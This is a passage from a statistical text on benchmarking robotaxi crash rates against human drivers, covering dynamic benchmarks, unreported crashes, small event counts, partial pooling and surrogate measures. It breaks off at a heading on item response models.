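A *benchmark population* is a comparison group, usually human drivers, whose event rate shows how hard the conditions are. The analyst divides the system's event rate by the benchmark's. If a fleet has 1.0 crashes per million miles on streets where human drivers have 4.0, its ratio is 0.25. If the fleet moves to streets where human drivers have 5.0 and its own rate stays at 1.0, the ratio falls to 0.20, a 20% improvement that the raw rate does not show.

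Weighting driving exposure against a human benchmark requires an event that happens to both automated and human drivers, such as a crash, an insurance claim or hard braking. Interventions can't be used because nobody supervises an ordinary driver.

For years most comparisons used the average human rate for a whole county or country. Robotaxis don't spread their miles evenly over a county, though, and the places where they concentrate change as the service grows. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, proposed a human rate that moves with the fleet. They built it in five steps:

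1. Take the police-reported crashes of 2022 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Maricopa (Phoenix) counties. Keep passenger vehicles on surface streets, since Waymo then drove almost entirely on those, and locate each crash on the map.
2. Estimate human mileage on each road by multiplying its length by its average daily traffic, from a federal database.
3. Divide the map into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculate the human crash rate in each.
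4. Find how many of Waymo's 21.9 million driverless miles, up to June 2024, fell in each cell.
5. Average the human crash rates, weighting each cell by Waymo's miles there.

In symbols,

dynamic benchmark = Σ (Waymo miles in cell × human crash rate in cell) / total Waymo miles

This is equivalent to weighting each human crash by Waymo's share of miles in its cell divided by the human share. Overlap was nearly complete, since only about 0.01% of Waymo's miles fell in cells without human mileage, and the team excluded those miles.

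Multiplying the human benchmark crash rate by Waymo's mileage gives the number of crashes expected if people drove the same routes. Dividing Waymo's actual crashes by that number is a form of indirect standardisation that uses human crash rates for each stratum. The resulting ratio has the same weakness as the hospital ratios when the mix of driving changes.

### How far the benchmark moved

In San Francisco, reweighting raised the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, a factor of 1.38, because Waymo was driving disproportionately in districts where people crash often.

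| | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Any injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Airbag deployed | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Serious injury or worse | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Fatal | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

The fatal-crash factors rest on few events, and none is clearly different from 1.

Chen and colleagues made a separate adjustment for time of day, in San Francisco only. Waymo drove 40.5% of its miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% for human drivers, so human driving in those hours got a weight of 1.68. The morning commute got a weight of 0.60. The weighting raised the benchmark by 7% for police-reported crashes and 16% for airbag crashes. The human figures date from 2016. The federal mileage data are not broken down by hour, so the team could not adjust for place and time together. Multiplying the place and time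 adjustments would be wrong if, as seems likely, the busy districts are also the ones where people drive at night.

When reading a trend, the change in the factor over time matters more than its size. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with a below-average crash rate, and the factor started below 1. It rose as the service spread to the northeast of the city, then levelled off. In Phoenix, Waymo's early fleet of Chrysler minivans stayed in the suburb of Chandler and had a factor of 1.01. The Jaguars that replaced them also cover downtown and Scottsdale, and had a factor of 1.14. If both fleets had crashed equally often per mile, a fixed county benchmark would have shown no progress, while the dynamic one would have shown an 11% improvement.

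All five researchers worked at Waymo, which looks better when the human benchmark is higher. But they used public crash and traffic data, and Waymo publishes its mileage by cell, so others can repeat the calculation. The cells are coarse enough that a quiet street and a dangerous junction can fall in the same square kilometre, so the method probably misses some of the difference in risk.

### Making human and robotaxi crashes comparable

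Matching the places where the two groups drive is not enough. Lin and colleagues note that a rate per mile settles little by itself, because the comparison still depends on how the analyst builds the benchmark. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) gives fifteen recommendations for such studies. They came from a working group of academics, insurers and companies, including Waymo and its then rival Cruise, and are now the starting point for an international standard. The most important is to make both the crashes and the exposure of the two groups comparable. Where doubt remains, the checklist recommends testing other assumptions or choosing the one that makes the automated system look worse.

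The human benchmark must count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a robotaxi company counts each crash of one of its own vehicles. When two human-driven cars collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. Across the United States, the rate of crashed vehicles is 1.8 times the rate of crashes, so using the crash rate would understate the human rate by 44%.

The checklist also recommends crashes per mile over miles per crash, the form journalists favoured for disengagements. A gain of 250,000 miles per crash cuts the crash rate by 25% if the starting point is 750,000, but by half if it is 250,000.

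#### Crashes that people don't report

Until 2025, the federal order required robotaxi companies to report almost any contact, while human drivers don't tell police about roughly a third of their injury crashes and more than half of all their crashes. Researchers have adjusted for this difference in reporting in three main ways.

A comparison between robotaxis and human drivers can adjust for unreported human crashes in three ways. The first is to scale up the human count. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, the true number is 1 / 0.68 = 1.47 times the recorded one. Waymo uses this correction for its injury benchmark and acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit each city. The second is to compare only crashes that are hard to overlook, such as those that set off an airbag, which leaves far fewer events. The third is to read each robotaxi crash report and keep only the incidents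 that an ordinary driver would have reported. This avoids guessing how many human crashes are missing but depends on the judgement of whoever reads the reports.

#### Freeways

Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so the share of miles driven on them affects any comparison of crash rates. The checklist offers three treatments: drop freeway crashes and miles from the human data, weight the human data to the fleet's share of freeway driving, or analyse the two kinds of road separately. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets because the company has driven too few freeway miles for a reliable result. In the cities that the insurance institute IIHS studied, 22% of the crashes that people reported were on interstates and freeways, which the results below do not cover.

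Weighting the human benchmark by road type will matter more as robotaxis use freeways. If a fleet moved 20% of its miles to roads where it crashes half as often per mile, and the benchmark still covered only surface streets, the ratio of the fleet's crash rate to the benchmark would fall by 10% with no change in the software.

### The latest comparisons

On September 24, 2026, Waymo announced results for all its driverless miles through June. The 271.3 million miles included 82% fewer crashes with any injury than the dynamic benchmark predicts for people, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. Waymo gives these rates of injury crashes per million miles:

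| | Million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The headline reduction remains large under the most obvious objections to the benchmark. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the overall reduction would be 74%. If the 2024 factors still hold, removing the weighting by place would lower the reduction from 90% to 86% in San Francisco and from 65% to 53% in Los Angeles. The 95% figure is less precise because it compares only about three serious crashes with 58 expected, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

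Waymo also reported 82% fewer injury crashes at 170 million miles, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) gives the same figure at 220 million. A running total can hide recent changes, but these two totals imply a reduction of about 78% to 86% over the newest 50 million miles, allowing for rounding and assuming a similar benchmark. Waymo's overall advantage therefore held roughly steady. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, suggests tracking recent performance with rolling windows or blocks of equal mileage, and advises researchers to choose the window before seeing the results.

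#### The IIHS study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of 977 incidents involving several companies from 2021 to 2024. They discarded about a quarter, mainly because the incident was off public roads, wasn't really a crash or happened under manual driving. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the other 736 to the police, even counting the doubtful cases.

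Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

| | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

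The judgements about police reports are subjective, but the team counted uncertain cases against Waymo. Of the 64 cases, 39 were "maybe" cases, and without them the reduction would be 88%.

Austin looks like an exception only because Waymo had driven 555,000 miles there and had two crashes. Two events are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. (A later section covers how to combine such thin data with results from other cities.)

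Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the weak result in San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable, but the choice of area probably matters more. Teoh and colleagues used human figures for the whole urban area, including Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. Waymo's 1.56 is 73% lower than the 5.86 that Chen and colleagues found for San Francisco County, and 81% lower than their reweighted 8.08. These comparisons are rough because the years and vehicle types don't match exactly, but the same Waymo crashes can yield a reduction of 35% or 81% depending on which human drivers are used for comparison.

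#### Los Angeles

*Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, with another 186 in 2026 by October 5. The rate fell from 57 collisions per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Total crashes rose while the rate fell because the cars drove far more miles.

The drop of about 90% in the crash rate is a poor measure of improvement, though. Waymo drove only 140,000 driverless miles in Los Angeles in 2023, so that year's rate of 57 crashes per million miles represents about eight crashes. By 2024 the rate had already fallen to roughly 14, if all 69 crashes involved driverless cars. Some of the later drop may come from a change in reporting, because the federal order raised its damage threshold in June 2025. The figures also include very minor contacts, and there is no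 human benchmark to show whether the new streets were harder.

### When the human figures change

The ratio of a robotaxi's crash rate to the human crash rate can change just because the human rate changes. If more people buy cars with automatic emergency braking, the human crash rate should fall and the ratio would rise, even if the robotaxi drove exactly as before.

The measured human crash rate can also change when people's driving doesn't. In the IIHS figures for Phoenix, people had about 110,000 crashes in each of 2023 and 2024, but the official estimate of their mileage fell by 18%, so their crash rate rose from 4.56 to 5.55 per million miles. In San Francisco, the mileage estimate rose by 29% and the human rate fell from 2.72 to 2.03. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting.

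These shifts are large enough to distort a trend:

| Change from 2023 to 2024 | Phoenix | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's crash rate | −37% | −42% |
| Human crash rate | +22% | −25% |
| Waymo's ratio to people | −48% | −23% |

Waymo's rate fell by a similar amount in the two cities, but the ratio improved twice as much in Phoenix. Chance also affects these figures. Across all cities, Waymo's rate fell by a third between the two years, from 16 crashes in 9.1 million miles to 47 in 40 million. Because there were so few crashes in 2023, the true change could be anywhere from a 62% fall to an 18% rise.

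An analyst can avoid most of the problem by fixing the human rate in each cell at its value for one year and updating only the weights. The benchmark then changes only when the fleet changes where it drives. Chen and colleagues did this for San Francisco by applying 2022 crash rates to Waymo's changing routes. A fixed benchmark gradually becomes outdated, so a claim about present safety needs a current one. As with the hospital ratios, publishing both parts of the ratio shows which one changed.

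### What is hard for people may be easy for a machine

Using people as a gauge assumes that the machine finds the same conditions hard. Waymo's own data give reason to doubt this. People have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo has only 1.2 times as many. Across the five cities, its injury rate is only weakly related to theirs. Its lowest rates of airbag crashes are in Austin and Atlanta, where the human rates are highest. (Those two cities have few Waymo crashes, and Waymo reached them later, presumably with better software.)

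If driving doesn't get harder for the machine where it gets harder for people, the benchmark over-corrects. If a fifth of Waymo's total mileage moved from San Francisco to Los Angeles and every city's crash rates stayed the same, the headline figure would change from 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers to 76% fewer. Crashes relative to the human benchmark would rise by 36% even though the cars were no worse in either city, and moving mileage in the other direction would look like progress.

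Night driving could have the same effect. In San Francisco, the human rate of police-reported crashes is 30% higher in the evening and overnight than from mid-morning to mid-afternoon. Some of that difference must come from alcohol and tiredness, which don't affect a computer. A fleet with the same crash rate at all hours would lower its ratio to the human rate by 23% just by moving its daytime driving to the night.

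Conditions can also be harder for driverless cars than for people. The San Francisco power cut that stopped many of Waymo's cars was presumably less of a problem for human drivers, who can wave each other through when the traffic lights fail. A human crash benchmark would barely reflect the difficulty it caused for Waymo.

Waymo's mix of crashes also differs from that of human drivers. Waymo has 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers do, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle runs into the back of another. These rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes and a sixth of those expected of human drivers. The robotaxi is usually the vehicle in front. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars struck the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles struck Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

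The ratio of the fleet's crash rate to the human benchmark works best for tracking a trend within one city and over a stable mix of hours. Across a large expansion, the fleet's own crash rates in each area better show which conditions are hard for it.

### Disputes about the human standard

Streetsblog USA calls the human standard "way too low", and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a robotaxi safe, since the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo replies that the average is the right benchmark for measuring its effect on today's roads, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both are right, because they are answering different questions. Goodall has estimated a crash rate for a "model driver" from studies that recorded people at the wheel. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's claims over 25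 million miles with those of people driving recent cars. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims than those drivers and 88% fewer than drivers in general, so newer cars account for little of the gap.

A benchmark can also overstate how often humans crash, which makes automated cars look safer by comparison. Cruise compared its cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, using a study that put their crash rate at one every 15,414 miles, or 65 per million miles. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises that study because it had established a lower rate with high confidence for a small area, but applied a higher one to the whole city. Most of the gap between 65 and the police-reported rate of 5.86 probably comes from counting minor contacts, which is a reason to check how each source defines a crash before comparing rates.

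Robotaxis also often drive empty, which makes their injury figures look better because nobody is inside to be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was on board. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. This is a good reply and suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the difference.

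According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that Waymo's cars use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and that the worst crashes are rare. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes.

The journalist David Zipper, quoted in Streetsblog NYC (2026), objects that even if each robotaxi mile is safer, cheap rides could replace public transport and add so much driving that total crashes rise. Waymo replies that its service would have to increase all driving by more than 80% for that to happen. This is wrong, because if every robotaxi trip replaced a train journey, even a 1% increase in driving would add crashes. Robotaxis have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers have 3.77, so the total falls only if at least 18% of robotaxi miles replace human driving. That seems likely for a service that competes with taxis, but crash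 rates per mile don't measure it.

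## Estimating trends from few events and in new conditions

Adjusting a trend for conditions means dividing the events among strata, which soon leaves too few in each when the events are rare. The imaginary fleet's 40% improvement on easy roads is estimated from 90 interventions in year 1 and 30 in year 2. With counts that small, the true improvement could plausibly be from 9% to 60%. On hard roads, with 100 and 300 interventions, the range is 25% to 52%. Robotaxi companies have far fewer serious crashes than that, and may have had none in a city they have just entered.

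### What a small count can tell

The standard model for rare events is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events happen independently and at a steady rate. If the rate is λ and the exposure is n, the expected count is μ = λn, and

probability of exactly k events = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

The standard deviation of the count is √μ, so 100 events give a rate with an error of about 10%, and halving that error takes four times as many events. For two periods with a and b events,

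standard error of the log of the rate ratio ≈ √(1/a + 1/b)

The smaller count has the larger effect in this formula. Waymo notes that in its comparison with human drivers, adding more human data barely narrows the interval once those data cover 100 million miles. A company that compares its system with last year's version lacks such a large reference group, so both counts add noise.

If no event has occurred in n units of exposure, the probability of that result is e^(−λn). It drops below 5% once λ exceeds about 3/n, so 3/n serves as an upper 95% bound on the rate. Waymo had no crashes with a serious injury or death in three of its cities through June 2026, and lists the reduction compared with human drivers as 100% in each. The bounds are less flattering (rates are per million miles):

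| | Million miles | Upper bound, 3/n | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's rate is almost certainly well below the human rate in Los Angeles and probably below it in Austin, though perhaps not by much. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes over Waymo's Atlanta mileage, and at that rate there is a 15% chance of having none. When Waymo (2026) first included Atlanta in its analysis, Waymo had driven only 5.4 million miles there and the bound was 0.56, more than twice the benchmark.

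### How many events a trend needs

Suppose an analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall at the usual 5% significance level, with equal exposure in both periods. If the new rate is r times the old one, the first period must contain about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/r) / (ln r)² events

| Fall in the rate | Events in first period | Events in second period |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 25 |
| 20% | 355 | 284 |
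| 10% | 1,493 | 1,343 |

At its rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo would have to drive about 530 million miles to record 355 crashes. It drove 51 million in the second quarter of 2026, so at that pace each period would have to last more than two and a half years. Waymo has had about three serious crashes in 271 million miles, so recording 355 of those would take about 32 billion miles per period. Counting serious crashes is therefore not a practical way to detect a 20% improvement in them between two software releases.

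These figures are minimums for a single rate with no adjustment. Detecting the same fall separately in each of five strata requires about five times as much data.

### Partial pooling

An analyst with few events in one city could use that city's own rate, which is noisy, or the average rate of all cities, which ignores any real difference. *Partial pooling* takes a weighted average of the two:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate, where Z = w / (w + K)

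Insurers have used this formula since about 1970 to set premiums for customers with short claims histories. They call Z the *credibility weight*. Here w is the city's exposure, and K is the variance within cities for one unit of exposure, divided by the variance between cities. A city with exposure equal to K gets a weight of one half. If the events follow a Poisson distribution, K is the average rate divided by the variance of the cities' true rates.

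Take the IIHS comparison of Waymo with human drivers, in which Austin had two crashes in 555,000 miles, or 3.60 per million, against 1.28 for all cities. Suppose the true rates of different cities have a standard deviation of 0.3. Then

K = 1.28 / 0.3² = 14.2 million miles

Z = 0.555 / (0.555 + 14.2) = 0.04

estimate = 0.04 × 3.60 + 0.96 × 1.28 = 1.37

Austin's estimated rate is now close to the average. With a standard deviation of 1.0 instead, K would be 1.28 million miles, Z would be 0.30 and the estimate would be 1.98. The estimate depends heavily on how much cities differ, which is hard to learn from four of them.

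On average, partial pooling gives smaller errors than using each city's own rate, because it biases estimates based on little data toward the average. But this also means that a city where the system really is three times worse will look normal until it has had enough crashes to outweigh the data from other cities. If a fleet keeps entering new places, the pooled trend will be slow to show trouble there, where it is most likely. Publishing each city's own count next to the pooled estimate at least lets readers see where the two disagree.

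### Adding terms for conditions, place and version

A hierarchical model extends partial pooling to several groupings at once. A typical one for crashes is

log(rate) = baseline + conditions + city + software version + city × version

The conditions term uses measured variables, such as the share of driving at night or the density of intersections. The city term covers whatever else makes a city harder or easier. The version term matters most for reading trends, because it estimates how the rate changes with the software after accounting for city and conditions. The last term, an interaction, allows for a release doing unusually well or badly in a particular city. Because the terms add on a logarithmic scale, each one multiplies the rate, so a version term of −0.22 means about 20% fewer crashes everywhere.

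The model assumes that the city terms come from a common distribution, usually a normal one centred on zero, and estimates its spread from the data. If the cities are similar, the estimated spread is small and the model pulls their estimates strongly together. It treats versions and interactions the same way. Separating the effect of the software from the effect of the city requires data from different versions driving in the same cities. If every new release went only to new cities, the version and city terms would be almost impossible to tell apart, and the result would reflect the modeller's assumptions.

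### A test on 648 Waymo crashes

Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied both methods to crashes that Waymo reported under the federal order between June 2025 and April 2026. The aim was to help insurers set prices in cities where a robotaxi company has little or no record. The simple credibility formula gave these results, with rates per million miles:

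| | Crashes | Million miles | Own rate | Weight Z | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |
| All | 648 | 116.0 | 5.59 | | |

Most of these crashes were minor. Jang puts the rate of insurance claims against Waymo at about 0.43 per million miles, less than a tenth of the crash rate. The federal order's higher damage threshold took effect on June 16, 2025, in the first month of the study. Since then, companies have not had to report a crash without injuries if another vehicle hits theirs and the damage is $1,000 or less. Waymo (2025) warns that minor crashes before and after that date are not directly comparable, so extending Jang's rates backwards would not give a reliable longer trend.

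#### The miles in each city

Waymo published no mileage for exactly these months, so Jang estimated a total of 116 million miles and divided it among the cities in proportion to the total driverless miles Waymo had driven in each through 2025. That gives too many miles to Phoenix, where Waymo has operated longest, and too few to cities where the service was growing quickly.

Published totals allow a check. EVMagz gives Waymo's miles by city through June 2025, and Waymo gives them through March 2026. The difference covers nine months of the study:

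| | Jang's million miles | Published, July 2025 to March 2026 | Jang's rate | Rate with published miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 34.2 | 2.90 | 3.9 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 37.2 | 6.98 | 6.8 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 35.4 | 7.23 | 5.3 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 12.6 | 10.15 | 5.9 |

The rates in the last column are slightly too high because the crashes cover a somewhat longer period than the miles. Even so, Austin goes from having by far the highest rate to the middle of the group, and the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest falls from 3.5 to about 1.7. Much of the apparent difference between cities came from how Jang divided the miles.

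#### The miles for each software version

The credibility weights are also surprisingly low. Phoenix had 134 crashes, enough to put its rate between about 2.4 and 3.4 using Jang's mileage, but the formula raises the estimate to 4.37. At that rate, Phoenix would have had about 204 crashes.

All four weights imply a K of about 56 million miles. If crashes within each city had varied only as much as in a Poisson distribution, the standard formulas would give a K of less than 1 million miles from the same figures, and even Austin would have a weight of about 0.9. Jang instead measured the variation within cities using cells that each combine a software version with a period of the study, and found it was about 25 times larger than Poisson variation. A cell's crash rate depends on its miles, and Jang does not report how many miles were driven with each version.

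The crash reports distinguish only three versions, and one of them, fifth-generation version 10, accounts for about 99% of the crashes. The hierarchical model's version terms are 1.81 for that version, −0.82 for fifth-generation version 9 and −0.96 for sixth-generation version 10. Taken literally, these terms mean that fifth-generation version 10 crashed 14 times as often per mile as fifth-generation version 9 (e^2.63) and 16 times as often as sixth-generation version 10. The three crash rates would have been similar if fifth-generation version 10 had also driven about 99% of the miles.

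I think the calculation gave the two minor versions far more miles than they drove, which is much more likely than Waymo's software becoming 14 times worse and then 16 times better. That error would explain both the extreme version terms and the large variation within cities. With the published miles and Poisson variation, K is about 3 million miles, and the weights are roughly 0.8 for Austin and 0.9 for the other cities. If crashes varied twice as much as under a Poisson distribution, the weights would be about 0.6 and 0.8, which would still give the cities' own records much more weight than Jang concludes.

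#### Predictions for new cities

Jang also used the model to predict crash rates in cities for which it had no crash record. The median predictions were 0.68 per million miles for Miami, 0.98 for Denver and 1.18 for Boston. All three are far below the rate in every city in the study, although the model treats Boston as most like San Francisco, where the rate was 6.98.

The formula for new cities adds the baseline, conditions and city terms but omits the version term, so it predicts the rate for a hypothetical version whose term is zero. The version Waymo was mostly using had a term of 1.81, which multiplies the rate by e^1.81, or about 6.1. Including it raises the predicted medians to roughly 4.2, 6.0 and 7.2, in line with the observed cities. These figures are approximate because the baseline and version terms are uncertain and related. An insurer who used the published figure to price crash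 coverage in Boston would expect about a sixth of the likely number of crashes.

An analyst looking for progress could make the same mistake in reverse, and might conclude from a rate of 7 in San Francisco and a forecast of about 1 for Boston that newer software had removed most crashes. A version term is evidence of progress only if the analyst knows how many miles each version drove, and where. Jang recognises that the public labels are too coarse and that insurers with mileage for each update could do better, but still treats the main version effects as well determined. I don't think they are, because the analysis lacks the mileage for each version in each place.

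#### Does a learned measure of similarity help?

Ordinary partial pooling treats every other city as equally relevant. Jang tried to improve on this by letting similar cities inform each other more. A small neural network learned to represent 5,239 map cells, each about 460 metres across, using their roads, population, land use and history of fatal crashes. It was trained to give similar representations to cells with similar human crash rates. Averaging over the cells gives a similarity score for each pair of cities, such as 0.91 for Austin and Phoenix and 0.54 for Los Angeles and San Francisco.

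To test this, Jang left out one city at a time and scored how well each model predicted the omitted city's crashes. Scores closer to zero are better. A single rate for all cities scored −133, ordinary partial pooling −28.2 and the learned similarity −30.2. Two simpler measures of similarity also did slightly worse than ordinary pooling, though all the models except the single rate changed order between runs.

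Jang's mileage figures exaggerate the advantage over a single-rate model. Most of the single-rate model's penalty (−87) came from Phoenix, where those figures made the crash rate look unusually low. With the published mileage, the Phoenix penalty would be about −18. Jang also calls the single-rate model "no pooling", but using one rate for all cities is complete pooling.

Jang then used simulations to estimate how many cities it would take to show that the learned measure helps. When city risks followed the learned similarities and each city had 40 crashes, it took about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of seeing an advantage over a simpler measure. More miles in the same four cities would hardly help, because the main source of noise is the small number of cities. The simulations assumed that the measure works, so they show how large a fair test must be but can't be evidence for the measure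 itself. Waymo now operates in more than twelve cities, but at about 5.5 reported crashes per million miles, each city would need about 7 million miles to reach 40 crashes.

### Reliability growth models

Engineers who repair a system as it fails expect the failures to become less frequent. A *reliability growth model* describes this with a Poisson process whose rate changes as exposure builds up. In one common form,

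expected failures after t miles = a × t^b

If b is below 1, the system is improving. With b = 0.7 and 100 disengagements in the first 100,000 miles, the model predicts 62 in the next 100,000.

*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) applied such models to California disengagements from four companies, adjusting for mileage. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), Pan, Hong and Xie fitted a simpler trend to 479 disengagements between December 2017 and November 2019. They estimated each company's monthly percentage change in disengagements per mile.

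Waymo's disengagement rate appeared to fall by about 2.1% a month, or 22% a year. But disengagements come in clusters, for example when one fault affects many cars in the same week. The variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice that of a Poisson distribution, and Pony AI's was about three times. The standard correction for this *overdispersion* is to multiply the standard error by the square root of that ratio. After the correction, Waymo's trend could have been anything from a 47% fall to a 13% rise per year. The declines at Cruise and Pony AI remained clear after the correction, and Zoox showed no clear trend either way. With twice the variance, detecting a 20% fall would also take twice as many events, about 710 in the first period instead of 355.

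A growth model that includes only mileage treats every change in the rate as a change in the system. If the imaginary fleet kept its year-2 software but went back to its year-1 mix of roads, the model would show a 65% improvement. Pan and colleagues suggest adding the software version and other changes as variables. For AI agents, these variables could include the agent's tools and memory, and exposure could be measured in task-hours or tool calls.

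Forecasting from a growth curve also requires assuming that past repairs predict future ones. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) discusses the risks of extrapolating disengagement trends to support claims about safety. It notes that even a constant-rate model may apply only while the vehicle and its conditions stay statistically the same.

### Carrying a safe record into new conditions

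A company with a long record of safe driving elsewhere has some reason for confidence when it enters a new city, but how much is hard to say. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, count failure-free driving from the old setting at a reduced weight and add it to driving from the new one. They combine this with *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the analyst states only a few defensible prior beliefs about the failure rate, rather than the complete set that ordinary Bayesian statistics requires. The method gives a cautious bound that holds for every complete set of beliefs consistent with those few.

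The 3/n bound shows why the weight matters, though it leaves out the prior beliefs. Suppose a fleet has driven 10 million miles in one city and 1 million in another, without a serious crash in either.

| Weight on the old miles | Effective miles | Bound for the new city, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 3 million | 1.0 |
| 1 | 11 million | 0.27 |

The bound varies by a factor of 11, and neither city's crash-free miles can determine the right weight. The weight has to come from other evidence, such as how well records carried over in earlier expansions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues demonstrate the method on a numerical example, so its accuracy in a real expansion is still unknown.

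Another approach limits exposure while the evidence is weak. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company expands its driving in stages. At each stage, the company calculates a conservative probability of completing a limited amount of future driving without failure. Safe driving raises that probability and can justify a larger next stage. This seems to me the more practical use of a short record, because the company needs to justify only the next stage. If the software or conditions change, the company still has to judge how much of the old evidence counts.

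### When frequent events can stand in for rare ones

Near misses, hard braking and minor crashes supply far more data than serious crashes. Their use as substitutes depends on a simple identity:

serious crashes per mile = near misses per mile × share of near misses that become serious crashes

If near misses fall by 20% but the share that turn into serious crashes rises by 25%, the rate of serious crashes stays the same. A substitute measure shows the trend in the rare event only if that share is stable, and the analyst has too few rare events to check the share directly.

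Waymo's figures show that the share of injury crashes that are serious can differ greatly between human drivers and an automated system. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every serious one. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes. At the human ratio, it would have had about ten serious crashes, but it had three. A shortfall that large would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Many of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, which may tend to be less severe. Using injury crashes as a substitute for serious ones would have understated Waymo's advantage here, but a different change in the mix of crashes could just as easily lead to an overstatement.

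Disengagements are an even weaker substitute. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses their rate as a proxy for a vehicle's reliability, which is reasonable if most of them reflect technical faults. The rate can be misleading as a proxy for crashes, because early takeovers raise it while preventing some crashes.

A substitute for a rare event is most believable when only one well-understood step separates the two on the same path to harm. Suppose a coding agent can delete a database only through a checkpoint that blocks unauthorised deletions. Its attempted deletions are then a good substitute for actual ones, as long as the checkpoint stays the same and someone tests how often it fails. The total number of rule violations would be much less informative. Pan and colleagues note that most failures of AI agents are benign but a few are catastrophic, so the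 total can fall while catastrophic failures become more common.

Simulation can supply rare events without assuming a fixed share. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use *importance sampling*, which makes dangerous situations more common in the simulator and then gives each one less weight. If cars cut in front of the test vehicle 100 times as often as in real traffic, each resulting crash counts as a hundredth of a crash. The estimated crash rate is unbiased for the simulated traffic and takes far fewer simulated miles to produce. Its accuracy for a real city depends on how closely the simulator reproduces ordinary driving there, including how often people cut in.

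## Item response models for tests that keep changing

By the time developers replace a saturated test with a harder one, they may have withdrawn the old systems, so nobody can run the old and new systems on both tests. The analyst then has one system's failure rate on the old test and another system's rate on the new one. An *item response model* can put both systems on one scale by jointly estimating each system's ability and each test item's difficulty. Educational testers use such models to compare students who took different versions of an exam.

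### Ability and difficulty

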